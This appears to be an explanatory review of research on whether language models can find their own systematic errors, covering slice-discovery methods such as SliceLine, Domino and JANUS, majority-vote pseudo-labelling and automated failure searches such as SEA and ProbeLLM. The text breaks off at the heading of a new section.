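# Can AI models find their own blind spots and generate the training data to correct them?

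## What is a model's blind spot, and what would repairing one require?

A blind spot is a systematic error that a model's ordinary behaviour and confidence do not reveal. An error is systematic when the failures have something in common. For example, a model has a blind spot if it gets nearly every sum with a negative percentage wrong, but not if it makes unrelated mistakes on one sum in a thousand. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) formally defines an image classifier's blind spot as a set of images that share a property humans can recognise and on which the classifier does significantly worse than on the rest. Such a set is one kind of slice. Slice discovery, the automatic search for slices with high error rates, normally starts from data whose correct labels are already known.

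Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write questions, grade answers and produce training examples. In principle, a model could use these abilities to look for its own blind spots and write the data to remove them, with much less human supervision than developers now provide. Whether this works depends on the kind of error and on how much outside information the model receives.

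### How models learn

A language model is first pretrained to predict the text of a very large collection of documents. The mix of material that this collection represents is called the training distribution. Some topics are common in it and others almost absent, and models tend to be most dependable on inputs that resemble it. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, typically questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces several attempts, each attempt is scored, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely, so the model doesn't need an answer to copy.

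Synthetic data are training examples written by a model. A teacher model is a separate, usually stronger, model that writes or answers examples for the one being trained. A verifier decides whether an answer is acceptable, and can be a person, a program, a proof checker, another model or the model itself. The best verifier has the ground truth, meaning the correct answer established independently of the model. Without it, developers sometimes ask the model the same question many times and use the most common answer as a pseudo-label, which they treat as correct. The answers, or samples, vary because the model chooses its words partly at random.

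### Unknown unknowns

*Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) uses Donald Rumsfeld's phrase "unknown unknowns" for cases in which a model is confident and wrong. Its example is a classifier that keeps advertisements off web pages with hate speech. Such pages made up less than 0.1% of the web, so random checking is impractical. If the classifier is right 95% of the time on both hateful and harmless pages, a reviewer has to read about 20,000 pages to find one hateful page that it missed. The usual shortcut is to inspect the cases where the model is least certain, but this finds "known unknowns", errors already flagged by the model's low confidence.

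Attenberg and colleagues paid members of the public up to 50 cents for each page that fooled the classifier, with higher payments for errors the classifier had made more confidently. For hate speech, 27% of the submissions exposed an error, compared with 9% of a sample spread evenly over the classifier's confidence levels. For adult content, the figures were 25% and 16%. About a quarter of the errors that participants found were pages the classifier had passed as harmless with 100% confidence. A new classifier could learn to sort the participants' finds, so the finds had a pattern. It did badly on the errors from the ordinary sample, so the two searches were finding different kinds of errors.

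Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, automated part of the search for blind spots. Suppose the training photographs contain only black dogs, and cats that are white or brown. Colour alone separates the two animals, so the trained model confidently calls a white dog a cat. Their method groups the data by visible features and by the model's confidence, then sends a limited number of queries to an "oracle", an outside source of true labels, focusing on the groups where errors keep turning up. They considered an oracle unavoidable because the model's own confidence gives no useful hint. Ahn, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *ESCAPE*, add a second cause of blind spots, which is misleading patterns in the training data. If most dogs in the training photographs stand on grass, the model may call a cat on grass a dog.

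### Three kinds of blind spot

There are more ways to look for blind spots in a language model, because anyone can ask it the same question in different forms. It helps to separate three kinds of blind spot, because different signals expose them.

Unused knowledge is a blind spot in which a model misses an error in its own output that it can recognise in another setting. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) isolated this by placing the same wrong answer in either the user's message or the model's own reply. On average, 14 open models without a built-in reasoning stage reached the right answer about a third as often when the error was in their own reply. Those errors were planted, but when Tsui took errors that models had actually made and presented them as the user's, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8%. They may have missed the rest because they lacked the knowledge or because the test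 failed to bring it out.

For plain facts the share looks larger. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could read the opening of a Wikipedia passage and supply the fact that came next. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did so for 95–98% of the facts. When they had neither the passage nor a chance to reason first, they could not reliably answer questions about roughly a quarter to a third of the facts.

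The signal that a model has unused knowledge is a contradiction between its answers in two settings. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, look for contradictions without an answer key. For instance, they ask a model for an example of a concept, then ask the same model whether the example is valid. If it answers "no", one of the two responses must be wrong, but the test doesn't show which.

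A confident error is a blind spot when the model gives the same wrong answer each time and finds no fault with it. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun et al., 2025) counts an error as constant only if the model's most likely answer is wrong and 15 further samples all mean the same thing. On a set of science questions, errors that varied from sample to sample became much rarer as models grew, while constant errors stayed level or rose slightly. A detector that measures disagreement between samples identified constant errors about as well as chance, and sometimes worse. Detecting them therefore requires an answer key, a computation or perhaps another model. A larger Llama model shared only 9.6% of one Qwen model's constant errors.

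Consistent answers are not necessarily correct. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared ten models on medical mistakes that physicians had validated and found that the more self-consistent models reproduced more of the mistakes, even after allowing for their medical test scores. This pattern held only between models, and within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict where the mistakes lay.

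A coverage gap is a blind spot on inputs so rare in the training data that the model seldom produces or tests them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derives a lower limit on the error rate for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should give false answers on at least about 20% of birthday facts. (Later training can teach it to answer "I don't know" instead.) These errors need not look confident. When asked three times for Kalai's birthday, one model gave three different wrong dates, so comparing its answers would have revealed the problem. But a model that writes its own test questions will probably favour the topics it saw most, so it may not ask about the rare ones. It helps to have an outside source of information about which inputs exist,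 such as records of real use, a catalogue of topics, or people who enjoy looking for unusual cases.

These kinds of blind spot overlap. The white dog is a coverage gap that produces a confident error, and many failures on rare facts are failures to use knowledge the model already has. Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro could complete 94.5% of facts from the least-visited Wikipedia pages when given their original context, compared with 99.5% from the most-visited. But it could answer direct questions about only 63.3% of the rare facts it could complete, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. Training the model on those rare facts as if they were new would address missing knowledge, when the problem is recalling what it already knows.

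### The four steps of a repair

Whoever carries it out, a repair has four steps:

1. Produce an input that exposes the failure.
2. Recognise the model's answer as a failure.
3. Obtain a correct answer.
4. Train on it without doing damage elsewhere.

A model may manage one step and fail the next. Coverage gaps tend to stop it at the first step, while confident errors tend to stop it at the second. If the model has knowledge it isn't using, it can reach the correct answer when something prompts it to re-examine the question.

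In the early work on classifiers, the second and third steps were the same. If a page is either hateful or harmless, anyone who knows that "harmless" is wrong also knows the right label. The steps are separate for open questions, because someone can know that a tax bill of $4,310 is wrong without knowing the correct amount.

The fourth step can undo the other three. Attenberg and colleagues warned that loading the training data with a model's biggest mistakes can be catastrophic, just as a few extreme points can pull a fitted line away from the rest. They also noted, however, that a technique called boosting gains a great deal from giving errors extra weight. Kalai and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which fine-tuning on new information first lowered the rate of false statements and later raised it. Repeated training on model-written data can also cause model collapse, a loss of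 quality or diversity over successive rounds.

### How much comes from outside

Developers describe very different systems as self-improving. The survey by Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, uses the term for any loop that runs without continuing human annotation, and explicitly allows teacher models and verifiers inside it. So for any such system one has to ask what it receives from outside. From most to least, the sources are:

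- Ground-truth labels, which settle both whether an answer is wrong and what the right one is.
- A stronger teacher, which can answer almost any question at length but makes mistakes of its own.
- A program or proof checker, which often returns little more than "pass" or "fail", and only on tasks that a machine can check.
- The model's own judgement alone, which can bring out what the model already holds but adds no new facts.

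This ranking is by the amount of information, not its reliability; a proof checker errs far less often than a teacher. The choice of questions also provides information, so a model that practises on competition problems has received some from the people who picked them, even if it never sees the answers.

In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) tested whether checking answers by running code improves on training a model with only its own majority votes. A small mathematics model scored 7.7% on problems from AIME 2024, a hard school competition. Reinforcement learning on its majority votes raised the score to 15.8%. Giving answers that passed the code check more weight in the vote raised it to 20.8% instead. On an easier set, the check added only 1.6 points, less than the variation between runs. The check was also not fully independent,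 because a language model first had to translate each solution into code.

### A worked example

Suppose that a model answers 100 tax questions ten times each, with these results:

| Questions | The ten answers | Search for disagreement | Majority-vote label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | Reliably right | Passes them | Right |
| 20 | Mixed | Flags them | Right or wrong |
| 10 | Same wrong answer every time | Passes them | Wrong |

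The search flags 20 questions and passes the other 80 as sound. The model gets 10 of those 80 wrong, but nothing in the thousand answers distinguishes them from the 70 it gets right.

Taking a majority vote over more samples does not correct an answer the model usually gets wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates errors caused by an unlucky small sample from errors that occur because the model's most common answer is wrong. For questions with two possible answers, the chance that the sampled majority differs from the model's most probable answer is at most e^(−2mγ²), where m is the number of samples and γ is the distance between the model's chance of being right and one half. This bound shrinks quickly as m grows, but it covers only the first kind of error. If the model is right 60% of the time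 on a question, a vote of 11 samples is right about 75% of the time and a vote of 101 about 98%. If the model is right 40% of the time, those figures fall to about 25% and 2%. Larger votes therefore make the label more consistent even when it is wrong, and Wang and colleagues conclude that wrong majorities generally cannot be identified without outside supervision.

Fine-tuning on the voted answers makes the 10 constant errors, which were already nearly certain, even more likely. Reinforcement learning that scores each answer against the others in its batch has no effect while all ten answers agree. If a correct answer appears, it loses the vote and training makes it less likely. Liao and colleagues describe the resulting loop, in which rewarding the popular wrong answer increases its share of the next vote.

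The training also affects the mixed questions. Suppose each has two competing answers, and the more common one appears six times in ten and is right on 12 of the 20 questions. Before training, 804 of the 1,000 answers are right. If the training succeeds completely, the model always gives the majority answer, which is right on 82 of the 100 questions. Accuracy rises from 80.4% to 82%, but the number of questions the model always gets wrong rises from 10 to 18, and searching for disagreement among its answers no longer flags any questions.

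*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes rewarding a majority answer only when agreement is strong. Here, that would leave the 20 mixed questions without a positive label and avoid the eight new constant errors. It would still accept the original 10 constant errors, because their agreement is perfect.

A full answer key would expose all 10 errors. A stronger teacher would expose those where its answer differs from the model's. A tax calculator would catch arithmetic errors, but if the model misread a rule before writing the calculator, the calculator would contain the same mistake. Showing the model its own answers as someone else's might lead it to correct one of the 10, if Tsui's rate for natural errors also held for tax. Checking these answers can't reveal errors in tax situations that nobody thought to include among the 100.

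## How well do slice-finding methods locate systematic errors?

Slice discovery takes a trained model and a labelled dataset and returns groups of examples on which the model does badly. The dataset should be held out from training, because models usually do better on examples they have seen. Each group needs a high error rate and coherence, meaning that its members share something a person could put into words. A random handful of the model's mistakes has an error rate of 100% but no coherence, while photographs taken at night form a coherent group that the model may handle well.

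Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, define the problem formally. The inputs are a classifier and n labelled examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where x is an input and y is its correct label. Let S be 1 for the examples in a slice and 0 for all others. The classifier underperforms on the slice if

accuracy(S = 1) < accuracy(S = 0) − ε,

where ε is a margin that the user chooses. The output is a set of slicing functions ψ₁, …, ψₖ, each of which takes an example with its label and returns 1 for "in" or 0 for "out". The search succeeds if, for every true slice, at least one function picks out mostly members of that slice:

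P(S = 1 | ψ = 1) > β,

where β is another threshold. This requires precision but not completeness, so a function that picked out only ten members of a thousand-member slice would pass.

### Searching recorded attributes

Some datasets record attributes of each example, such as a customer's age group or the length of a question. A slice is a combination of conditions on these attributes, such as "gender = female and degree = PhD". Slice Finder, introduced in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018), can search these combinations in two ways. A decision tree repeatedly splits the data into groups that don't overlap. A lattice search starts with single conditions and adds more, and its slices can overlap.

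Slice Finder reports a slice only if the model's errors inside and outside it differ by a large enough amount and the difference passes a significance test. It prefers slices with few conditions, and once a broad slice qualifies, it skips the narrower ones inside it. In *SliceLine*, Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021) object that this can hide the slices with the worst errors. They also wanted a guarantee of finding the top slices, which Slice Finder's shortcuts don't give. Such a guarantee is difficult because there are so many possible slices, about 3.7 quadrillion for twenty attributes with five values each.

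SliceLine gives each slice S a score:

score = α(r − 1) − (1 − α)(n/|S| − 1)

Here r is the slice's error rate divided by the error rate of the whole dataset, |S| is the number of examples in the slice, and α sets how much the error rate counts relative to size. Suppose a model gets 1,000 of 10,000 questions wrong and α is 0.95. A slice of 500 questions with a 40% error rate scores 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 19 = 1.9. A slice of 100 questions with a 60% error rate scores 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 99 = −0.2, and SliceLine discards it because it keeps only slices that score above zero. At α = 0.5 the formula reduces to ½(n/|S|)(p − 1), where p is the slice's share of all errors. Since p is at most 1, no slice can score above zero.

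SliceLine doesn't have to evaluate every combination of conditions. Adding a condition can only remove examples from a slice, so if "female and PhD" falls below the minimum size (by default 32 examples or 1% of the data, whichever is larger), the search skips every narrower slice within it. Sagadeeva and Boehm also derive an upper limit on a slice's score from the sizes and errors of the broader slices that contain it, which rules out many more slices.

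Both systems can search only combinations of attributes that somebody recorded. If nobody noted the weather in a collection of road photographs, they cannot search for "stop signs in snow".

### Clustering when nobody recorded the attributes

Images and free text usually lack useful attributes, so later methods group examples by their embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an input, and similar inputs have similar lists. Domino, by Eyuboglu and colleagues, uses embeddings from CLIP, a separate model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts. CLIP gives a photograph and the phrases that describe it similar embeddings, which allows Domino to name the groups it finds.

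Domino then fits a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of overlapping clusters. Each cluster has a typical embedding, a typical mix of correct labels and a typical mix of predictions by the classifier. The likelihood of an example with embedding z, label y and prediction ŷ is

Σⱼ P(cluster j) · P(z | j) · P(y | j)^γ · P(ŷ | j)^γ.

The fitting procedure alternates between estimating how strongly each example belongs to each cluster and using those estimates to update the clusters. The exponent γ controls how much labels and predictions count relative to appearance, and Eyuboglu and colleagues set it to 10.

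Suppose a classifier has learned to treat sky as a sign of birds and wrongly finds a bird in a photograph of empty sky. Two equally large clusters match the photograph's embedding equally well, and 90% of the images in each have no bird. The classifier predicts "bird" for 80% of the images in cluster A and 20% of those in cluster B. The odds that the photograph belongs to A rather than B are 4 to 1 with γ = 1, but 4¹⁰ to 1, or more than a million to one, with γ = 10, so at the higher setting the classifier's mistakes dominate the grouping.

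Domino fits 25 clusters and returns those with the largest gap between labels and predictions. In cluster A, 10% of the images contain a bird, but the classifier predicts a bird in 80%. Adding the differences for "bird" and "no bird" gives a gap of 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, compared with 0.2 for cluster B. False alarms and missed birds in the same cluster would cancel out, so Domino separates them by starting each cluster from examples with one combination of label and prediction.

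To describe cluster A, Domino averages its embeddings and subtracts the average embedding of all images labelled "no bird". The difference represents what distinguishes the cluster. Domino compares it with thousands of candidate phrases and returns the closest match, ideally "a photo of sky". These phrases also come from outside sources. For one image collection, they were built around the 10,000 most common words on English Wikipedia.

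### Recovering planted slices

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases in which they knew which slice it should find. To create each case, they made one kind of example rare in the training data, tied the label to an irrelevant feature, or corrupted the labels of one subgroup. They kept only the cases where the trained classifier underperformed on the chosen slice. Domino identified 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For ordinary photographs, Domino's top description was the slice's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of slice.

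On photographs with a spurious correlation, a baseline that only grouped examples by their correct label and the classifier's prediction beat Domino's mixture model. This makes sense, because if a classifier mistakes every empty sky for a bird, grouping its false positives together already isolates the slice.

In another comparison, relevant to whether a model could find its own blind spots, the researchers clustered the classifier's own internal activations instead of embeddings from outside models, and precision on ordinary photographs fell by nearly 15 points. The loss was much smaller for slices caused by an irrelevant correlation. A classifier that relies on sky to detect birds has to represent sky internally, but it may have no useful representation of something it rarely saw.

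Plumb and colleagues obtained better results using a model's own representation. Their method, PlaneSpot, compresses the classifier's activations to two dimensions, adds its confidence and clusters the result. They compared it with Domino and two other methods, Spotlight and Barlow. They first generated images of simple shapes and trained classifiers to detect squares. They mislabeled training images with certain combinations of features, so they knew every blind spot. To find a blind spot, a method had to return groups of images that each lay at least 80% inside it and together covered at least 80% of it. For real photographs, they lowered both thresholds to 50%.

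| Method | Blind spots found, synthetic images | Blind spots found, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 9% |

Every method did much worse on photographs, even with the easier thresholds. The methods also did worse when a model had more blind spots, often because they merged several into one group. Most methods had more trouble with narrowly defined blind spots, such as "elephants with people", than with broader ones, such as "zebras". On the synthetic images, between 2% and 9% of the returned groups matched no blind spot. Plumb and colleagues couldn't calculate this figure for photographs because an apparent false alarm might be a real blind spot they hadn't planted.

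### Can people tell what the groups have in common?

Researchers already know what the examples in a planted slice have in common, but for a natural slice someone has to work this out before collecting or writing more examples like them. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested this step in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* with 15 computer science students who had some machine learning experience. The researchers trained a model to recognise objects in everyday photographs, without planting any errors, then took slices from Domino, PlaneSpot and a baseline that drew misclassified photographs at random.

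Each student saw 12 slices without knowing which method had produced them. For each slice they looked at 20 photographs and described a group on which the model might underperform, such as "broccoli on pizza". The researchers then searched for photographs that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 points below its accuracy on the object in general. Of the 180 descriptions, 136 had enough matching photographs (at least 15) for this check.

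Students who looked at Domino's slices were right 73% of the time, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for the random errors. Only Domino's advantage over the random errors was statistically significant. PlaneSpot had found more planted blind spots than Domino on photographs from the same collection, so success with planted blind spots may not predict which method is more useful for natural ones. The study is small and covers one model and five types of object.

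Descriptions of coherent groups were no more likely to be correct. Those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, about the same as the 61% for all descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot slices. This is probably because these methods look for errors and leave out similar examples that the model got right. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a model that is right on 90% of photographs of zebras with people. If a method returns only the other 10%, a user may conclude that the model always fails on such photographs.

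Students also disagreed about what they saw. The three students who looked at each slice gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices, and three different descriptions for 30%. Developers should therefore measure the model's error rate on a fresh sample that fits a description before writing training data from it. Otherwise, the new data may target a group where the model has no systematic error.

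### Language models and newer methods

Open-ended text often has no single correct answer, so it's less clear what counts as an error. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing how well two language models predict existing text. The word that came next in the text is the correct answer, so nobody has to label anything.

BehaviorBox represents each word by the probability that each model gave it and an embedding of its context. A sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each input with a few features from a large set, then learns 3,000 features from these representations. BehaviorBox keeps a feature if, for a typical word among those that activate it most strongly, the models' probabilities differ by more than 0.1 or by a factor of more than about 2.7. Claude 3.5 Sonnet names the features, and the researchers correct or discard bad names.

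Tjuatja and Neubig applied BehaviorBox to about 80 million words and to models from the Llama 2 and OLMo 2 families. The larger models were better at predicting archaic spellings and dialect, and versions trained for chat were better at conversational phrases. Comparing Llama and OLMo models of the same size revealed the most features, even though their average scores were nearly identical. Most of the evaluation consisted of reading the results, but one test used new text to check whether a model that was better at predicting a word or symbol also wrote it more often. Six of the eight differences tested were significant. BehaviorBox cannot expose a weakness that both models share equally, and some weaknesses it does find, such as predicting tab characters poorly, are different from giving users false answers.

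In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) start from individual errors and ask a person to help group them. They report that GPT-5, asked for a one-word answer, said that Montreal is further north than London. It also said that someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go south. A person could confirm that both answers are wrong and belong in the same group. The method trains a small classifier on such judgements, and the person next judges the examples the classifier is least certain about.

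In tests on online comments labelled for toxicity, this method reached accuracy comparable to full labelling on several slices with 2% to 10% of the slice labels. For comments that readers had marked "disagree", the best version classified 85.8% correctly after 250 labels out of a possible 12,504. A simpler classifier needed 1,000 or more labels to reach 81% to 83% on the same slice. Slices with distinctive vocabulary, such as comments about women or Christians, were easier. The dataset's creators had defined all these slices in advance, so the experiment measured how few labels a person needs to mark out a known slice. It did not test whether the method would find a slice that nobody had thought of.

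In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) aim to explain errors through the model's own reasoning steps. They use concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts that people understand, such as a bird's size and wing colour, and then choose a label from those predictions alone. CB-SLICE finds the concepts that most affect the model's output on misclassified examples, then clusters the examples by the model's predictions for those concepts.

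This separates two causes of error that need different fixes. Sometimes the model gets a concept wrong. In one test, it confused a handwritten 3 with a 2 and so added two digits incorrectly, which suggests training on more varied 3s. In other cases, it gets every concept right, but the combination is rare in its training data. Men with blond hair and no "big nose" label made up about 1.5% of their group in a dataset of celebrity photographs, and the model misclassified them as women. The natural remedy would be to add more examples of that combination.

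On four datasets with known slices, using models that learned concepts and labels together, 83% to 100% of the top ten examples in CB-SLICE's best-matching groups belonged to the right slice. Domino's figures on the same models were 41% to 86%. But CB-SLICE was given much more information. For the bird dataset, people had annotated 112 concepts describing the birds, as well as the land or water background that caused the planted errors, so the method did not have to identify background as a possible factor.

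### Choosing the largest of many differences

Any method that examines many possible slices will find some that look bad by chance. Suppose an auditor tests 41 properties that have nothing to do with a model's errors, each at the usual 5% significance level. On average, about two will appear significant, and if the tests are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one will. The auditor is then likely to report the largest difference, which chance has probably exaggerated the most.

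*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) introduces a procedure called JANUS to deal with this. The paper's main example is an audit of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial language model, on 160 questions about linked tables. A typical question asks for a project's renewal code. In the easy version, one table gives the code directly. In the hard version, the model has to look up the project's vendor, then the vendor's subsidiary, then the subsidiary's code. The model answered 102 questions correctly. In one wrong answer, it returned the vendor's identifier, as if it had stopped after the first lookup.

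JANUS compares the error rate of questions that have a property with the error rate of those that don't:

lift = error rate with the property − error rate without it

Questions that needed the long chain of lookups had an error rate of 65%, compared with 7.5% for the rest, a difference of 57.5 percentage points.

To see what chance alone can produce, JANUS creates decoys. It takes a real property and shuffles its yes/no values among the questions, which keeps the group sizes but breaks any connection with the errors. It then estimates the share of false discoveries at a given threshold τ:

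estimated false share = (L/K) × D(τ) / R(τ)

L is the number of real properties and K is the number of decoys. R(τ) is the number of real properties with a lift of at least τ in either direction, and D(τ) is the same count for decoys. If no real property passes, the formula divides by 1. JANUS uses the lowest threshold that keeps the estimate at or below 10%.

This audit had 10 properties and 200 decoys. Six properties passed, with a threshold of about 25 points. If 12 decoys had also passed, that would suggest 10 × 12/200 = 0.6 false passes among the real properties, which is 10% of the six passes and the maximum allowed. So at most 12 decoys can have passed.

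Repantis and colleagues used only half of the questions for this selection. They then measured the selected properties again on the other half, where the lift had to be at least 10 points in the same direction. All six passed:

| Property of the question | Error rate with it | Error rate without it | Lift in first half | Lift in second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long chain | 65.0% | 7.5% | +67 | +48 |
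| Long chain and indirect question | 72.5% | 24.2% | +55 | +42 |
| Long chain, indirect question and confusing names | 70.0% | 31.4% | +44 | +34 |
| Long chain and confusing names | 62.5% | 27.5% | +27 | +42 |
| Long chain and flattened tables | 57.5% | 29.2% | +27 | +30 |
| Needed rows near the end of the tables | 22.5% | 50.0% | −25 | −30 |

The first five rows mostly reflect one problem, the long chain, which the researchers had built into the task. The audit therefore confirms that JANUS can recover a very large known effect.

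They also audited the same model on samples from two public benchmarks, MuSiQue and LongBench v2, and confirmed no patterns. On the same results, SliceLine returned groups with error rates of 55–57% on MuSiQue and 85–93% on LongBench, compared with 44% and 51% overall. JANUS had not tested those combinations, so some may be real. But a separate analysis of LongBench shows that a first measurement can mislead. Of 34 properties, 20 had a lift of at least 10 points in the first half of the data. Only one stood out from the decoys, and its lift shrank from 36 points to 5 in the second half. With samples of about 100 questions, Sagadeeva and Boehm seem too optimistic in arguing that large minimum group sizes and manual inspection make false discoveries unlikely.

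The absence of confirmed patterns is also weak evidence that none exist. Repantis and colleagues simulated audits of the same sizes with one real pattern in each. They detected a 5-point difference in at most 1% of simulations, a 10-point difference in 1.5% to 3.7%, and a 15-point difference in 3.8% to 9.7%. Detecting a pattern 80% of the time required a difference of about 37 points with the MuSiQue sample and 47 with the LongBench sample, and many blind spots worth repairing would be smaller than that.

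Larger datasets help, but rare slices need a lot of data. By the researchers' approximate formula, a 15-point rise over a 40% error rate would pass the second-half check 80% of the time with about 280 questions in that half if the slice contains half of them, or about 780 if it contains a tenth. A true difference of exactly 10 points would pass only about half the time, no matter how many questions there were, because JANUS accepts only differences of at least 10 points.

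JANUS's decoys offered no advantage over the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, an established statistical correction. At the same 10% setting, Benjamini–Hochberg confirmed the same six patterns and none on the benchmarks. When the researchers shuffled the errors so that no pattern was real, it produced false confirmations in about 1.5% of trials, compared with 2.6% to 8.5% for JANUS. The more useful parts of JANUS are fixing the list of properties in advance and checking the selected patterns on data not used to select them.

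### What the labels have already done

Slice discovery starts after the first three steps of a repair are complete for the examples in the dataset. Somebody has already supplied the inputs, and the labels show which answers are wrong and what the right ones are. BehaviorBox is a partial exception, but it still relies on text that people wrote. Slice discovery can generalise from 52 wrong answers about renewal codes to the hypothesis that "the model fails on long chains of lookups", which a person or a model could use to write thousands of new practice questions.

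Slice-finding methods are valuable for confident errors, because the labels expose them, but they help less with coverage gaps. Domino did worst on rare slices, which also provide the fewest examples for a statistical check. If the dataset has no examples of a case, the method has nothing to cluster. For example, road photographs taken only in warm countries cannot show that a model misses stop signs in snow, however good the labels and search method are. Finding such a failure requires new data, such as photographs of stop signs in snow or, for a language model, new questions.

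## Can models find failures by writing their own tests?

A language model can write new test questions, so people don't have to collect them. In an automated failure search, one model proposes an input, the model under test (the target) answers it, a verifier scores the answer, and the result guides the next proposal. If the target gets a question about a minor painter wrong, the next question might be about another minor painter; otherwise, the search might move to a different subject. The target can propose its own inputs, but usually a different model does.

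Early systems automated only parts of this loop. In AdaTest (2022), a language model suggested tests and a person kept the useful ones, which were then used to prompt the model for more. MultiMon (2023) looked for pairs of sentences that CLIP represents almost identically despite their different meanings, then had a language model describe what the pairs had in common and write more of them. AutoBencher (2024) retrieved pages on a given topic from a knowledge base and wrote questions from them, steering towards pages that models did poorly on. Later systems such as ReverseGen also train the question writer to cause failures more often.

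### Searching an encyclopedia for factual errors

In *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, Song, Ding and colleagues (2025) introduced a search method called stochastic error ascent (SEA). It draws its questions from English Wikipedia, which they divided into 28.8 million paragraphs. Testing a model on all of them would cost far too much, so SEA relies on failures being clustered, meaning that a model that fails on one paragraph will probably fail on similar ones.

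The search works as follows:

1. Choose 40 paragraphs spread over 13 subject categories.
2. Have GPT-4o write 25 multiple-choice questions about each paragraph, including rewordings of the same question, along with the answers.
3. Put the questions to the target without showing it the paragraph. If it gets more than half of them wrong, the paragraph becomes a "source error".
4. Find the paragraphs whose embeddings are closest to the source errors, and draw the next 40 from these.
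5. Drop any source error that has stopped being useful, meaning that the target gets less than half of the questions wrong, on average, on the paragraphs it led to.

Twenty rounds produce 20,000 questions. When Song and colleagues replaced steps 3 to 5 with random choices, the overall error rate barely rose from round to round, so following earlier failures helps.

They tested eight models from 2024 and early 2025. One of them, GPT-4o, answered questions it had written, but the correct answers to those questions still came from Wikipedia.

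Song and colleagues compared SEA with two other methods, using GPT-4o to write the questions for all three. In one of these, Automated Capability Discovery, a model invents tasks from its own knowledge, without an encyclopedia. SEA found 40.7 times as many errors on the same budget, but this counts failed paragraphs for SEA and failed tasks for Automated Capability Discovery. The comparison with AutoBencher is easier to interpret because both methods produced the same number of questions. The models being tested got 38% of SEA's questions wrong on average, compared with 30% of AutoBencher's.

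Song and colleagues report that Automated Capability Discovery cost 599 times as much per error found as their method, and AutoBencher 9 times as much. A full run of 20,000 questions cost between about $29 and $77, depending mainly on how much the target model wrote before answering. If 38% of the answers were wrong, each wrong answer cost between 0.4 and 1 cent to find. Many of these were answers to reworded versions of the same question, so each distinct error cost more.

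SEA is good at finding coverage gaps. In one example, GPT-4o said that James B. Stump received his doctorate in 1998, when the correct answer was 2000. When the researchers started from random paragraphs instead of balanced categories, common topics among the failures included baseball, railway projects and Russian localities. Such a search needs an outside catalogue of topics. SEA uses Wikipedia, so it can't find errors about anything Wikipedia leaves out.

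### Dividing the search between new and known failures

A search that keeps building on the failures it has already found can use up all its questions on one kind of failure. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. At every step, ProbeLLM chooses between two strategies. "Macro" looks for new kinds of failure. It groups the questions asked so far, picks a typical one from each group and tells the question writer to produce a question on a different topic. "Micro" explores a known failure by changing details of an existing question, such as the names or quantities in it.

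ProbeLLM chooses the option with the highest score:

score = f/n + β√(ln N / n)

Here n is the number of times the search has tried the option, f is the number of failures those tries produced, and N is the number of tries across all the options being compared. The first term favours options that have exposed many failures, and the second favours options that the search has rarely tried. The constant β sets the balance between them.

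Suppose Micro has produced 18 failures in 30 tries and Macro has produced 4 in 10. With β = 1, Micro scores 0.60 + 0.35 = 0.95 and Macro scores 0.40 + 0.61 = 1.01, so the search tries Macro next even though a smaller share of its tries produced failures. With β = 0.5, it would choose Micro. ProbeLLM then uses the same rule to decide which earlier question to build on.

The question writer can search the web and run Python code to construct a question and establish its answer. Another model then compares the target's response with that answer. ProbeLLM accepts only questions with a definite correct answer, which makes this comparison easier but excludes most open-ended writing tasks.

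Finally, ProbeLLM sorts the failures into types. It writes a short description of what went wrong in each case, embeds this together with the question, and clusters the results. A language model then names each cluster based on its typical failures, the failures at its edge, and the most similar questions that the target answered correctly. Including the correctly answered questions is meant to prevent the overgeneralisation that Plumb and colleagues warned about.

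In the main experiment, GPT-5.2 wrote questions to test 12 other models. Each search started from questions in one of five existing benchmarks and ran for 100 steps. The tested models got between 31% and 90% of the new questions wrong, depending on the model and benchmark. For four models, Huang and colleagues also clustered the failures from the original benchmarks. These formed 2 to 6 clusters per model, compared with 10 to 19 for ProbeLLM's failures. For the five models with reported figures, the clustering left out between 32% and 51% of the failures as isolated cases. Each test case cost less than 10 cents on average to produce.

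### When the fault lies in the test

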